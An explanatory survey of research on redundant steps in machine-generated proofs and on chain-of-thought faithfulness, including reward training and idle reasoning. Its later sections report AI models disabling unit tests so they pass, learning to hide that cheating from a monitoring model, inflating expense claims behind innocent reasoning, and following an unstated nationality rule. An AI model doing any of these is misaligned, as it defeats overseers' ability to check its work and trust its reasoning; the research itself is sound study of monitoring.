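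An AI coding agent wrote the analysis software, so errors were a real risk. Aryal tested the measurements against mathematical results they had to obey. One test failed for more than half of the mathlib proofs it applied to, which exposed two errors in the software. After further corrections, the test passed for every proof.

The choice of mathlib as the standard probably matters more than any remaining software error. Mathlib's reviewers shorten proofs before accepting them, while the proofs in OpenAI's library may not have been shortened at all. In the human research projects, 26% of proofs are larger with their claims than without them. That is about halfway between mathlib and OpenAI, though this position is uncertain because the projects come from only two efforts. Unused claims are about as common in those projects as in OpenAI's.

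### Search, reward or automation

Automation accounts for much of the extra length and repetition in OpenAI's proofs, but not for the excess claims. Those could come from the reward, the way the prover searches, or the lack of an editor.

A reward for correctness alone permits unneeded steps, but a reward for short proofs does not necessarily remove them. NanoProof rewards shallower proofs more, where depth is the number of steps along the longest branch, yet Kripner and Straka could simplify most of its longer proofs. Depth misses some of the excess, because an unneeded step on a shorter branch does not lower the reward. The search also stops at the first complete proof it finds, and some of the steps it tries make no progress. In one run, 18% of otherwise valid tactics led back to a goal already reached in the same line of reasoning, and NanoProof had to filter them out.

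Search can produce needlessly long proofs even without a learned reward. Vampire, a conventional automatic prover, assumes that a theorem is false and derives consequences until it reaches a contradiction. For one statement in algebra, it found a 62-step proof so hard to follow that the mathematician Terence Tao challenged others to find an alternative. In *Tao's Equational Proof Challenge Accepted (Technical Report)*, Kondylidou, Blanchette and Heule (2026) had Vampire and a second prover, Twee, prove the intermediate results again, then combined the shortest pieces into a 20-step proof. The same method cut another Vampire proof from 151 steps to 10.

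Aryal's data include finished proofs but not the training runs behind them, so they cannot separate the effects of the prover's reward from those of its search. Researchers could test the effect of the reward by training the same prover with and without a length penalty and comparing its unpruned proofs of the same theorems. They could test the effect of editing by comparing mathlib proofs as contributors first submitted them with the versions that reviewers accepted. If the first submissions contain as many claims used only once as OpenAI's proofs do, the excess reflects a lack of revision more than anything peculiar to machines.

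## Reasoning steps that do not affect the answer

Lean can confirm that a proof still works without a given step, but a chain of thought has no such checker. A language model can reach the right answer from faulty reasoning, or without any reasoning, so a tester has to change the reasoning text and see whether the answer changes.

Much of the text in a reasoning chain looks removable. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a model works out how long Chandler must save for a 500-dollar bike. Chandler has 100 dollars in birthday money and earns 16 dollars a week, so saving the other 400 dollars will take 400/16 = 25 weeks. The model then repeats the division as a check, recaps the argument and restates the answer. A *load-bearing step* is one whose content the model uses to reach its answer.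 It is hard to tell from the text alone which of these sentences are load-bearing.

### Cutting, corrupting or replacing the chain

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) developed several tests that later researchers built on. They gave eight sets of multiple-choice questions to an assistant model with 175 billion weights, whose chains of thought averaged about four sentences.

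In the first test, they cut each chain after every sentence and asked the model for its answer at each cut. If the model already gave its final answer at a given cut, the remaining sentences had not changed it. The table shows four of the eight sets. The last column is the share of answers that changed, averaged over the cuts.

| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Answers changed by cutting |
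|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 28% | 43% | 44% |
| LogiQA (logic exam questions) | 42% | 43% | 26% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 71% | 66% | 12% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 2% |

Reasoning can affect answers without improving them. On LogiQA, the reasoning often changed the answer but hardly raised accuracy, and on HellaSwag it lowered accuracy.

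The second test put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. The eight sets ranked in almost the same order as in the first test. In a third test, Lanham and colleagues replaced the whole chain with dots to check whether the model only needed extra tokens to compute with, and accuracy did not improve. They also had a model reword the chains to check whether the exact wording carried hidden information, and accuracy stayed about the same.

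A smaller model, with 13 billion weights, relied on its reasoning more than the large one on seven of the eight sets. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a more capable model can more often answer without reasoning first. Results on addition problems supported this, as models relied less on their reasoning when they were larger or the sums were easier.

### Scoring each step

Cutting a chain of reasoning short shows when the answer stops changing, but it does not measure the effect of each step separately. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) score each step individually. They compare the original step with a copy whose numbers they have shifted slightly, for example from 8 to 6, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. Each time, they ask the model for an answer right after the step and record the probability of its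 original final answer.

Statisticians call the effect of a part, as defined earlier, an *average treatment effect* (ATE). Here it is

ATE = P(original answer, step intact) − P(original answer, step altered),

and the *True-Thinking Score* combines its values under the two conditions:

score = ½ (|ATE with earlier steps intact| + |ATE with earlier steps altered|).

The first term measures whether the answer depends on the step when the rest of the reasoning is sound. The second measures whether the step can lead the model to the answer when the rest is unsound. Taking absolute values counts a step as used even if it pushes the model away from its answer.

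Suppose a model has to find 20% of 50% of 80. It writes that half of 80 is 40 and that a fifth of 40 is 8, then checks the result with 0.1 × 80 = 8. With invented probabilities, the check might give these results:

| | Check intact | Check altered to "0.1 × 80 = 6" | ATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier steps intact | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Earlier steps altered | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The score is ½ (0.02 + 0.50) = 0.26. A tester who altered only the check would see a difference of 0.02 and might conclude that the check has no effect, although the model would use it if the earlier steps went wrong. If the model ignored the check, both differences would be close to zero. Zhao and colleagues call a step *decorative* if it scores 0.005 or less.

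The study tested eleven models with between 1.5 billion and 1.1 trillion weights. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps scored 0.005 or less, compared with about 35% for the much larger Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. High scores were rare. On the harder AIME competition, only 6.4% of the steps by a model with 7 billion weights scored above 0.3. Most of the low-scoring steps were calculations, which a reader would probably expect to matter.

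The score may miss useful early steps, because the model has to answer before it has written the later ones. On a hard problem, the model may be unable to give the final answer after the first step whether or not that step is correct, so the score will be near zero. Consistent with this, Zhao and colleagues found that later steps scored higher on average.

Some checks may also appear to have no effect because the test leaves the answer visible to the model. In one example, Nemotron3-Nano simplifies a trigonometric expression to cot x and then checks the result. Altering the check changed the model's confidence by less than one part in a hundred billion, even when the earlier steps were altered too. But the test changes only numbers, and "cot x" contains none, so the model could still copy its answer from the sentence before the check.

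Removing many steps at once gives more direct evidence. When Zhao and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps in Nemotron3-Super-120B's chains, the model kept most of its accuracy. Deleting the highest-scoring steps lowered accuracy quickly. They also trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 chains shortened in this way. Its reasoning on new MATH problems fell by about a third, from 732 tokens to 488, and its accuracy stayed at 88%. They report a 66% reduction, but that is about the share of tokens that remained.

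### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, returned to cutting chains short, this time with newer reasoning models. They cut each chain after every sentence, prompted the model for an answer and recorded its confidence, meaning the probability of the first token of its most likely answer. They then looked for the sentence that raised confidence the most. If pᵢ is the confidence after i sentences, the *commitment boundary* is the sentence with the largest value of

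pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁.

For example, if confidence starts at 0.20 and goes to 0.25, 0.30, 0.92, 0.95 and 0.94 over five sentences, the boundary is the third sentence, which raises confidence by 0.62. Real chains often have a similar jump. In 3,119 chains by gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

The boundary's position depended mainly on the model. Gemma-4-26B often reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. In the most extreme case, 87% of the text came after the answer had settled. Scalena and colleagues call this later text *epiphenomenal*, a philosophical term for something that accompanies a process without influencing it. Much of it expresses doubt or checks the answer again. The researchers excluded questions that the model could answer without reasoning, so these were not simply chains that the model never needed.

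They also corrupted the numbers before or after the boundary in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to AIME problems. When they cut the chain at the boundary and changed 20% of the numbers before it, the model kept its original answer in 61% of runs. When they kept the whole chain and changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, it kept its answer in 95%. With half the numbers changed, it kept its answer in 27% and 72% of runs, respectively.

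The 72% also means that heavy corruption after the boundary changed 28% of the answers. If the model had not used that text at all, errors there would have changed no answers. Some of the text therefore seems to be dormant, with no effect while it agrees with the answer but able to change the answer when it contains errors.

Finding the boundary this way requires generating a new answer after every sentence. To reduce this computation, Scalena and colleagues trained a *probe*, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input, to detect when the model had settled on an answer. Stopping the reasoning at that point cut the number of tokens in a typical chain by 6% to 55%, depending on the model and the problems.

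They describe the loss of accuracy as negligible, but its size depended on how cautiously they used the probe. With gpt-oss-20b on a set of 500 MATH problems, stopping at the first sign of commitment saved 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of the original accuracy. Waiting for five signs in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. On logic puzzles, using the probe saved only 6% of the tokens, yet accuracy fell from 97% to 86%. Cutting every chain at the same fraction of its length did worse, so the probe seems to detect something about the individual chain.

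### Swapping a step inside the network

A step edited by a tester may affect the model differently from one the model wrote itself. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) therefore left the text alone and changed the underlying activations, using the interchange intervention described earlier.

The test problems are chains of lookups among invented names. A prompt might state that the keeper of Dorvin is Salpo and that the rival of Salpo is Menku, then ask for the rival of the keeper of Dorvin. The model writes "Salpo" as its first step and answers "Menku". In a second run, the prompt makes Tiral the keeper instead, and Tiral's rival is Bosk. The tester copies the activations at "Tiral" from the second run into the first, replacing those at "Salpo". If the model uses that step, its answer should change from Menku to Bosk.

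In Qwen3-4B, swaps at the eighth of 36 layers produced the predicted answer 76.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for swaps at random places and 88.2% for editing the name in the text. The gap between text edits and eighth-layer swaps was largest on the easiest problems, at 20 percentage points with two lookups and 7 with six. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how often models use their stated steps, especially where the reasoning looks most fluent.

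Some of the gap may come from the activation test. When the researchers swapped the fact in the prompt and let the model rewrite its whole chain, only 83% of the answers changed as predicted, so even a step the model fully relied on might not reach 88%. A swap at the eighth layer also leaves the original name in the earlier layers, where the model can still use it as it continues writing.

The smaller Qwen3-1.7B passed the activation test less often, and its rate fell from 68% on problems with two lookups to 30% on problems with six. The larger model stayed between 75% and 79%. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane interpret the fall as a sign that the weaker model's reasoning turns into narration as problems get longer. But its text-editing score also fell, to below 50% at six lookups, so the model often failed to reach the predicted answer even when the changed name was in the text. After a change to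 the first step, the model still has to do five more lookups, and a weak model may get any of them wrong.

The rates may not apply to other kinds of reasoning. Each step in a chain of lookups depends directly on the one before, while problems in mathematics and programming can often be solved in several ways. Both models were also small and came from the same family.

### Why deleting one step usually changes nothing

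Nikankin and colleagues studied mathematical reasoning by five models, changing one step at a time. They deleted the step, replaced it with filler, reworded it, or replaced its activations with an average. In most cases, none of these changes meaningfully affected whether the model reached the right answer.

The bike problem suggests why. If we delete the sentence saying Chandler still needs 400 dollars, the number 400 remains in the equation that follows, in the check and in the recap. The sentences back one another up, like the duplicated check in `fare`, so deleting any one of them could leave the answer unchanged even if the model cannot solve the problem without the chain.

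Nikankin and colleagues therefore searched for a small set of steps that was enough to produce the right answer. They first removed steps that gave the answer away, then kept only the shortest opening part of the chain from which the model could still answer correctly. They then removed steps from this part one by one, starting with those that had the least influence on later text. They left a step out only if the model still answered correctly in at least four of five attempts and might plausibly have written the remaining text. As in Thompson's test of the tone detector, steps already removed stayed out while the next was tested, so the procedure could not discard both of two steps that backed each other up.

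On average, 18% to 31% of the steps in the opening part were enough. The opening part was 34% to 64% of the whole chain, so the essential steps made up very roughly 7% to 19% of everything the model wrote.

Many problems probably have more than one such set. When Nikankin and colleagues removed steps in random order, they were left with 22% to 33% of the opening part, nearly as little as with the guided order. A step that is unnecessary in one set may be essential in another, so it can be misleading to call a step idle without saying which others are present.

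Reading the text is a poor way to find the essential steps. In chains by gpt-oss-20b, for example, "Let's compute vectors" was essential and "13/9 = 52/36" was removable. Given the full chains, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model than those that wrote them, classified steps as essential or removable with at most about 60% accuracy. Probes on the activations of the model that wrote the chain reached about 80% or more, using only activations from before it wrote the next step.

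### Filler tokens

The tokens in a chain of thought can also help a model even when their content is useless. Lanham and colleagues (2023) found no benefit from filler dots, but *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that a transformer can learn to use them.

"Let's Think Dot by Dot" describes a small model, with 34 million weights, trained on a puzzle called 3SUM. The task is to decide whether any three items in a list of multi-digit items add up to a multiple of ten in every digit position. The items 10, 73 and 27 do, because 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. With twelve items, the model was right 66% of the time when it answered immediately, which is close to guessing. When it produced a row of dots before the answer, it was right every time.

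The dots help because a transformer computes separate activations at every position in the text, including the dots. The activations at one dot can hold the sum of the first two items, the activations at another can hold the sum of the first and third, and so on. The next layer can then compare all these sums with the rest of the list in parallel.

The model learned to use the dots only under special conditions. Half of its training examples had to contain written-out sums of pairs in place of the dots. When it trained on dots alone, accuracy on a slightly longer version of the task stayed at about 71%. Training on examples in which later steps depended on earlier ones did not teach it to use dots either. Dots provide room for many parallel calculations, but they cannot replace a long sequence of steps. In ordinary reasoning, the model can write down a result and start again from its first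 layer with that result as an input. A dot is the same whatever the model has calculated, so it cannot pass a result on.

Some large models now benefit from filler without such training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found that filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on systems of equations from 31% to 61%, and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. When DeepSeek V3 had to recall two numbers and add them, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, its accuracy rose only from 21% to 24%. Qwen 3 480B gained a little on a spelling task and nothing on addition.

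Brauer and colleagues also translated the activations at the filler into likely words and numbers, and had another language model choose among them. This recovered the intermediate results 82% to 94% of the time. To test whether DeepSeek V3 used this content, they copied the activations at the dots from one question into another. The first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the likely outputs for the second question, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

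If a model gives the same answer after its chain of thought is replaced with dots, it may not have needed the reasoning, or it may have done the calculation while processing the dots. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the whole chain with a single "..." because earlier work had found this more reliable than repeated filler. A single "..." also gives the model fewer tokens in which to do hidden calculation.

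### Words as stored results

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares a model writing a chain of thought to a person who solves a problem on a whiteboard but loses all memory every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. The words carry results between intervals, but they need not describe how the person got those results, and they may include abbreviations that nobody else understands.

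Their numerical example is the Catalan numbers, 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can calculate each new number from all the earlier ones, so it needs the list, but the list does not show how the program gets from 14 to 42. The program could also add 10 to every number it writes, giving 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. The calculation would still depend on every entry, but a reader who took the numbers at face value would misunderstand them.

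The example shows that a step can affect the answer without meaning what it appears to mean. It does not show that models use such codes in ordinary reasoning, and the rewording test by Lanham and colleagues is evidence against this for the model they studied. The whiteboard analogy also fits dots poorly. Someone who adds the same dot in every interval stores no result on the board, so dots help a transformer by giving it more room to calculate, not by recording intermediate results.

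### Is an idle step unfaithful?

Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Zhao and colleagues argue that decorative steps make chains of thought less trustworthy to people who read them to monitor models. If a model writes a careful check that has no influence on its answer, a reader may trust the answer more than the check justifies. Scalena and colleagues also treat the text after the commitment boundary as evidence of unfaithful reasoning.

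A check that finds no error should leave the answer unchanged. A recap may accurately repeat results the model used, and a summary may help the reader. Lanham and colleagues note that reasoning written after the answer is settled can still be a faithful account. Scalena and colleagues caution that text written after that point may have uses their test does not measure, such as adjusting the model's confidence or helping with follow-up questions.

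An idle step seems misleading only if it appears to do something that it does not do. A tester can find out whether a check would catch a mistake by planting one earlier in the chain. Zhao and colleagues found cases in which a model wrote a correct check after a planted error and still gave the wrong answer. They could make the model follow the check in up to about 51% of those cases by adding a fixed pattern to the activations at that step. Some checks therefore fail as checks, but the overall share of decorative steps does not show how many, because it also includes restatements and duplicate calculations, which may be accurate.

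### Task difficulty

Models seem to depend more on their reasoning when they cannot solve the problem without it. Lanham and colleagues found this with addition problems, and Scalena and colleagues found a similar pattern within chains. Chains from gpt-oss-20b averaged 688 tokens when the model confidently considered another answer before settling on its final one, compared with 306 when it went straight to the final answer. Models may therefore use more of the chain to choose between possible answers when problems are harder.

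Scalena and colleagues found that the amount of idle text depended more on the model than on the difficulty of the task, whereas a related study they cite had found a clear effect of difficulty. Scalena and colleagues excluded questions that the model could answer without reasoning, which removed the easiest cases and may explain part of the disagreement.

Results on model size also differ. Lanham and colleagues found that larger models relied less on their chains, while Zhao and colleagues found that larger models generally wrote fewer decorative steps. Both can be true, because a large model may need its chain less often but repeat itself less when it writes one. The models also came from different generations, and training with outcome rewards had led many of the newer ones to write much longer chains. To separate these effects, researchers could give models of several sizes the same problems,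 sort the problems by whether each model can solve them without reasoning, and measure the fewest steps each model needs in each group.

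## How reward training leaves useless reasoning behind

Under outcome reward, a sentence that contributes nothing to a right answer earns exactly as much as the calculation next to it.

### One reward for every token

A language model writes an attempt one token at a time, and the probability of each token depends on the question and on the tokens already written. After scoring the attempt, the *policy gradient* method changes the model's weights by

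η × A × Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | q, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

Here q is the question, yₜ is the token at position t, π is the probability the model gave that token, and η is the step size. The term ∇ log π is the direction to move the weights to make the token more likely. The *advantage*, A, measures how much better the attempt scored than expected. In GRPO, it is the attempt's reward minus its group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

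The advantage is the same at every position, so training pushes up the probability of every token in an attempt that beats the average and pushes down the probability of every token in one that falls short. (Tokens share weights, so a few probabilities may end up moving the other way.) The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as a case of the *credit assignment* problem, the difficulty of working out which of many actions led to a delayed reward.

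Suppose a model opens half of its answers with "Good question", which has no effect on its arithmetic. It makes four attempts at 17 × 6:

| Attempt | "Good question" | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 102 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Yes | 102 | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | Yes | 112 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | No | 92 | 0 | −1 |

Suppose a single number z sets the phrase's probability, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Each attempt pushes z by A × (1 − p) when the phrase is present and by −A × p when it is absent. The four pushes are +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and +0.5, which average 0.25. With a step size of 0.4, z rises from 0 to 0.1, and the phrase's probability rises from 50% to about 52.5%.

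This was luck, and other groups will push the phrase down just as often. On average,

expected change in z = η × Cov(advantage, phrase present),

which has the same form as the size equation for genetic programming. A useless phrase spreads steadily only if it tends to accompany success.

Reward training can easily strengthen a phrase that does nothing to improve the answer. Suppose a model sometimes multiplies by splitting 17 into 10 and 7, which works 80% of the time, and equally often guesses from memory, which works 40% of the time. It writes "Let's be systematic" in 90% of the attempts that split the number and in 10% of the others, though the phrase doesn't affect either method. Attempts with the phrase then succeed 76% of the time and attempts without it 44%, so training strengthens the phrase along with the method, much as branches hitchhike in Tackett's account. Once the model always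 splits the number, it succeeds 80% of the time with or without the phrase. The covariance between the phrase and success is now zero, so nothing removes the phrase, which has gone from half of the attempts to at least 90%.

### Biddulph's account

Caleb Biddulph's *Vestigial reasoning in RL* (2025) argues that much of the text in chains of thought arises in this way. Biddulph had expected reinforcement learning to trim reasoning until every token was useful, but came to see it as closer to evolution, which keeps whatever accompanied success.

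On this account, a model can learn a task either by writing out the deciding fact and then using it, or by going straight from the question to the answer in a single *forward pass* (one run through its layers). Early in training, attempts that state the right reason tend to succeed, so training reinforces them. But once the model can find the answer in a forward pass, stating the reason no longer raises the reward. The model then tends to keep whatever mixture of explicit and silent reasoning it has at that point.

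This could explain a result from Anthropic that Biddulph cites. Researchers put the expected answer in a model's prompt. Outcome reward at first made the model more likely to mention using that answer, but the improvement soon levelled off. Anthropic also found that chains of thought that left out the real reason for the model's answer were substantially longer on average than those that included it.

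### The loan test

The best-known test of the idea uses a model from Andy Arditi and colleagues' *Do models say what they learn?* (2025). The model, a chat model called Qwen2.5-7B, assessed applications for $5,000 loans. Each application gave the person's age, gender, education, job, nationality, income and expenses. The hidden rule was to approve every Canadian and reject every American. The model could earn up to 2 points for the right decision, and up to half a point each for using the requested layout and giving a valid answer.

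After about 150 training steps, the model had learned the rule, and its decisions matched the rule on 99.5% of 2,000 new applications. Yet its reasoning never cited nationality as a factor. For a 65-year-old man who spent $1,090 more than he earned, the model called the deficit a minor concern if he was Canadian, but described financial strain and a high risk of default if he was American.

Biddulph predicted that the model would decide much the same way without reasoning, and Arditi tested this by forcing it to begin with its recommendation. Agreement fell to 73.6% with the original prompt and to 81.3% with a prompt that no longer asked for reasoning.

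The baseline for those figures is 50%. The applicants were equally likely to be American or Canadian, whatever their other details, so a model that ignores nationality should agree with the rule half the time. If a model follows the rule in a share k of cases and guesses in the rest, its agreement is k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2 × agreement − 1.

| Condition | Agreement with the rule | Implied share of cases decided by the rule |
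|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | 99.5% | 99% |
| Immediate answer, prompt without reasoning | 81.3% | 63% |
| Immediate answer, original prompt | 73.6% | 47% |
| Ignoring nationality | 50% | 0% |

The model can apply much of the rule without writing anything. Biddulph calls the loss of accuracy small and attributes it to the unfamiliar format. The format probably matters, since changing the prompt recovered some of the loss. But measured from 50%, the model lost between a third and a half of what it had learned.

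Another experiment by Arditi and colleagues is more direct evidence against calling the reasoning "vestigial". They took 1,200 cases in which the reasoning did not mention nationality, changed the applicant's nationality in the prompt and left the reasoning unchanged. About 85% of the decisions stayed the same, so when the application and the reasoning disagreed, the model usually followed the reasoning. When Arditi let the model add to its reasoning before deciding, 75% stayed the same. When he deleted the second half of the reasoning and let the model rewrite it, only about 37% did.

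A commenter on the post replied that the model may have decided before it starts to write. The text would then be a convenient copy of the decision, and with more training or noisier text the model would learn to rely only on the nationality in the prompt. Arditi agreed that the text stores the decision. Another commenter pointed out that the reasoning often ends with a prediction of whether the applicant is likely to repay, which leaves little to decide.

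This suggests that the loan reasoning is misleading but still affects the outcome. Removing it causes a drop of 18 to 26 percentage points, so it isn't inert and therefore isn't vestigial in the strict sense introduced earlier. The remarks about deficits and retirement carry the verdict to the end of the text, much as the coded Catalan numbers carried a calculation without showing it. If the commenter is right, the loan reasoning might become vestigial later. Researchers could check this by repeating both tests as training continues.

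Arditi and colleagues found better support for the other half of Biddulph's account, the claim that training reinforces whatever accompanied success. They trained models on several rules and checked how often each model gave the deciding attribute as a reason. Models tended to give that reason more often after training if it had accompanied right answers beforehand, and less often if it had accompanied wrong ones. Most of these changes were modest.

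### Forty tasks with and without reasoning

A larger experiment found clearer cases of reasoning that had little effect on the answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with outcome reward on 40 tasks, including geometry, puzzles and operations on grids of numbers. They scored how much the model's confidence in its answer changed when they cut its reasoning short. This score fell during training on 19 tasks, and on 18 it ended below 0.1, which means cutting the reasoning short had almost no effect.

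They then trained the model again on the same tasks to answer immediately, without reasoning first. On tasks where the reasoning had become both unimportant and too vague for another model to follow, the version that answered immediately scored about 5 percentage points higher on average. On the other tasks, the version that reasoned scored 18 points higher. So on the first group of tasks, the reasoning model had improved without any help from the text it was writing.

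As Biddulph's account would suggest, if reasoning mattered on a task before training, it tended to matter afterwards, though the correlation was moderate (0.40). For eight tasks with idle reasoning, Yu and colleagues had the model imitate worked solutions by a stronger model, o3-mini, before reward training. With 64 examples, the importance score after reward training was about 0.4 instead of 0.05. Accuracy also improved, from about 30% without examples to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. Reasoning can therefore sometimes be idle on a task where it would help, because the model hasn't found any useful reasoning.

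Adding the importance score to the reward also made the reasoning matter more, and accuracy stayed about the same. Meta's researchers took a simpler precaution in *CWM* (2025), a report on a coding model. They removed mathematics problems that the model solved in all 32 attempts without reasoning, partly to avoid rewarding bad reasoning that preceded a memorised answer.

### OpenAI's test-deletion experiment

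One of Biddulph's examples comes from OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025). OpenAI gave a reasoning model unfinished programs and told it to make all their tests pass. The model sometimes cheated by disabling the tests instead of finishing the program. A second model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning and flagged plans to cheat.

In the example from ordinary training, the model writes a few lines explaining how to skip every test and then skips them. OpenAI also trained a version that received a lower reward whenever GPT-4o flagged its reasoning. That version cheated less and solved more tasks honestly, but GPT-4o missed nearly all of its remaining cheating. In OpenAI's example, this version spends several paragraphs looking for a bug in how a program counts "successions". It then proposes a repair, "or test adapted to behavior", and replaces the failing check with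 a line that does nothing.

According to the later explanation of the long text, the model begins with a habit of trying to solve the problem and cheating when it gets stuck. In ordinary training, it learns that announcing the cheat at once earns the most reward, because an honest attempt might fail. Under the penalty, an open announcement loses reward, so the model never learns to start with one. The attempts that earn reward try to solve the problem, end in a vague phrase and then cheat. Training reinforces all of that text, including the search for the bug, which no longer serves any purpose. Biddulph had first supposed that the text was a performance for the monitor or contained a hidden code, but this explanation requires neither.

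One reader asked why the model couldn't learn to skip straight to the vague phrase. Biddulph suggested that models may tend to open with something that looks like a plan, or that the two training runs differed by chance.

The long text in the example may not be useless. In it, the model works out that one test expects a count of 0 and that a particular function raises the count. The model then edits that test and names that function in a comment explaining the change, so the search for the bug may have helped it choose what to disable. OpenAI could check this by deleting the search, keeping the vague last phrase and seeing whether the model makes the same edit.

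Another commenter on *Vestigial reasoning in RL* ran a test like this on a simpler task. A model filed expense claims, and it got more reward for larger claims but lost reward if it openly planned to lie. It learned to write innocent reasoning and inflate the figures anyway. It kept inflating them when the commenter deleted the reasoning, so the inflation did not depend on that text. The commenter had not managed to produce a case where the cheating both needed planning and escaped the monitor.

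### Would a length penalty remove it?

The main objection to Biddulph's argument is that the examples are not typical. A commenter expected little vestigial reasoning in a model trained purely on outcomes, with a penalty for length, and tested on familiar kinds of input. OpenAI also penalised its model's reasoning, so it did not train purely on outcomes, and the commenter thought Anthropic's model might have been given unfamiliar inputs.

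Biddulph doubted the point about Anthropic but agreed that a length penalty would probably remove vestigial text. Yu and colleagues' experiment also counts against part of the objection, because training with outcome reward still produced idle reasoning, although it included no length penalty.

Such a penalty works like parsimony pressure in genetic programming, and has the same weakness. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) describes training a model with a billion weights on this reward:

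reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − 0.005 × number of tokens.

After 50 steps, the average answer to a set of school mathematics problems had shrunk from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, but accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. The average reward, which is accuracy minus a penalty of 0.005 per token, still rose from 0.147 (0.539 − 0.392) to 0.209 (0.356 − 0.147). With this penalty, a 20-token reasoning step lowers the average reward unless it raises the chance of a right answer by at least 10 percentage points, and many useful steps don't.

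Gentler pressure can shorten reasoning with little loss of accuracy. In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B to prefer concise, high-quality answers. Its reasoning became 19.3% shorter, and its scores on two sets of mathematics problems stayed within half a percentage point of the original. On harder competition problems, its reasoning grew longer.

Meta's *CWM* used a temporary length penalty. At first, a correct answer earned the full reward of 1 up to 8,000 tokens, and the reward then fell linearly to −1 at 64,000. The 8,000-token threshold rose over 10,000 training steps until the penalty disappeared. This restrained the rapid growth in length that Meta saw early in training, but it did not penalize useless sentences in chains of thought shorter than the threshold.

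Biddulph advises against length penalties anyway, because they could encourage a model to compress its reasoning into a code that people can't read. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who has made a similar argument, would rather have models babble than learn to choose their words carefully, since they might then also choose words to avoid suspicion. Lukas Finnveden replied that long texts are dangerous too, because they give a model more words over which to spread a hidden message. Biddulph also sees some value in vestigial text. Under a strong enough length penalty, the loan model would probably write nothing, whereas its unneeded reasoning gives hints, though unreliable ones, about what it used to consider.

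DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model with a mild length penalty, and on long logic puzzles the model drops verbs and spaces and shortens names. But these abbreviations often don't reduce the token count. "Dog" is one token, while the model's "Dg" is two, and one 92-token passage of this shorthand takes only 89 tokens when written out in full. The model also sometimes inserts Chinese phrases with mistakes typical of people who type Chinese by sound. The shorthand looks more like an imitation of human notes than an efficient new code, although a stronger penalty might have a different effect.

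### The dispute over illegible reasoning

Some chains of thought are so strange that readers can't tell whether they serve a purpose. Arun Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) examined 14 models and found that DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed random words, nonsensical phrases and foreign characters into their reasoning, then gave a clear answer. Cutting the reasoning off where it became illegible reduced accuracy by 53%. Jose took this as a sign that the illegible text contributed to the answers, but also listed vestigial tokens, hidden codes and accidents of training as possible explanations. The cut also removes any readable steps that come after it, so losing the illegible text may not explain the whole drop.

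In 2026 another researcher reran the R1 part of the study. Jose had used OpenRouter, which passes requests to companies that host AI models, and it had sent the requests to a host called Targon. The rerun used the same code and the same 100 difficult science questions, with three attempts at each, but a different host, Novita. In both cases GPT-4o graded the reasoning, giving higher scores to less legible text.

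| | Targon (original) | Novita (rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Chains scoring 7 or more | 20% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 37% | 41% |
| Incorrect answers | 40% | 29% |

On the questions where the original reasoning had been least legible, Targon's copy of R1 was wrong 78% of the time and Novita's 48%. The same model should not differ this much between hosts, so the most likely explanation is a fault in how Targon ran it. If so, much of the gibberish came from that fault and is not evidence of how DeepSeek trained the model.

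Jose found the rerun convincing and agreed that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He said that he should have checked how well each host's copy performed, and that the grader had sometimes marked reasoning as illegible when it was only hard to follow.

Jose still defended the narrower claim that illegible reasoning could be better than none, even though the rerun shows that R1 does better when its reasoning is legible. The researcher behind the rerun agreed, and had not tested what happens when the gibberish is removed. Jose had also compared 100 attempts at each of 100 questions and found very little overall relation between legibility and correctness. The 53% figure may be evidence about the copies of the models he tested, but it is weak evidence about R1 as DeepSeek released it.

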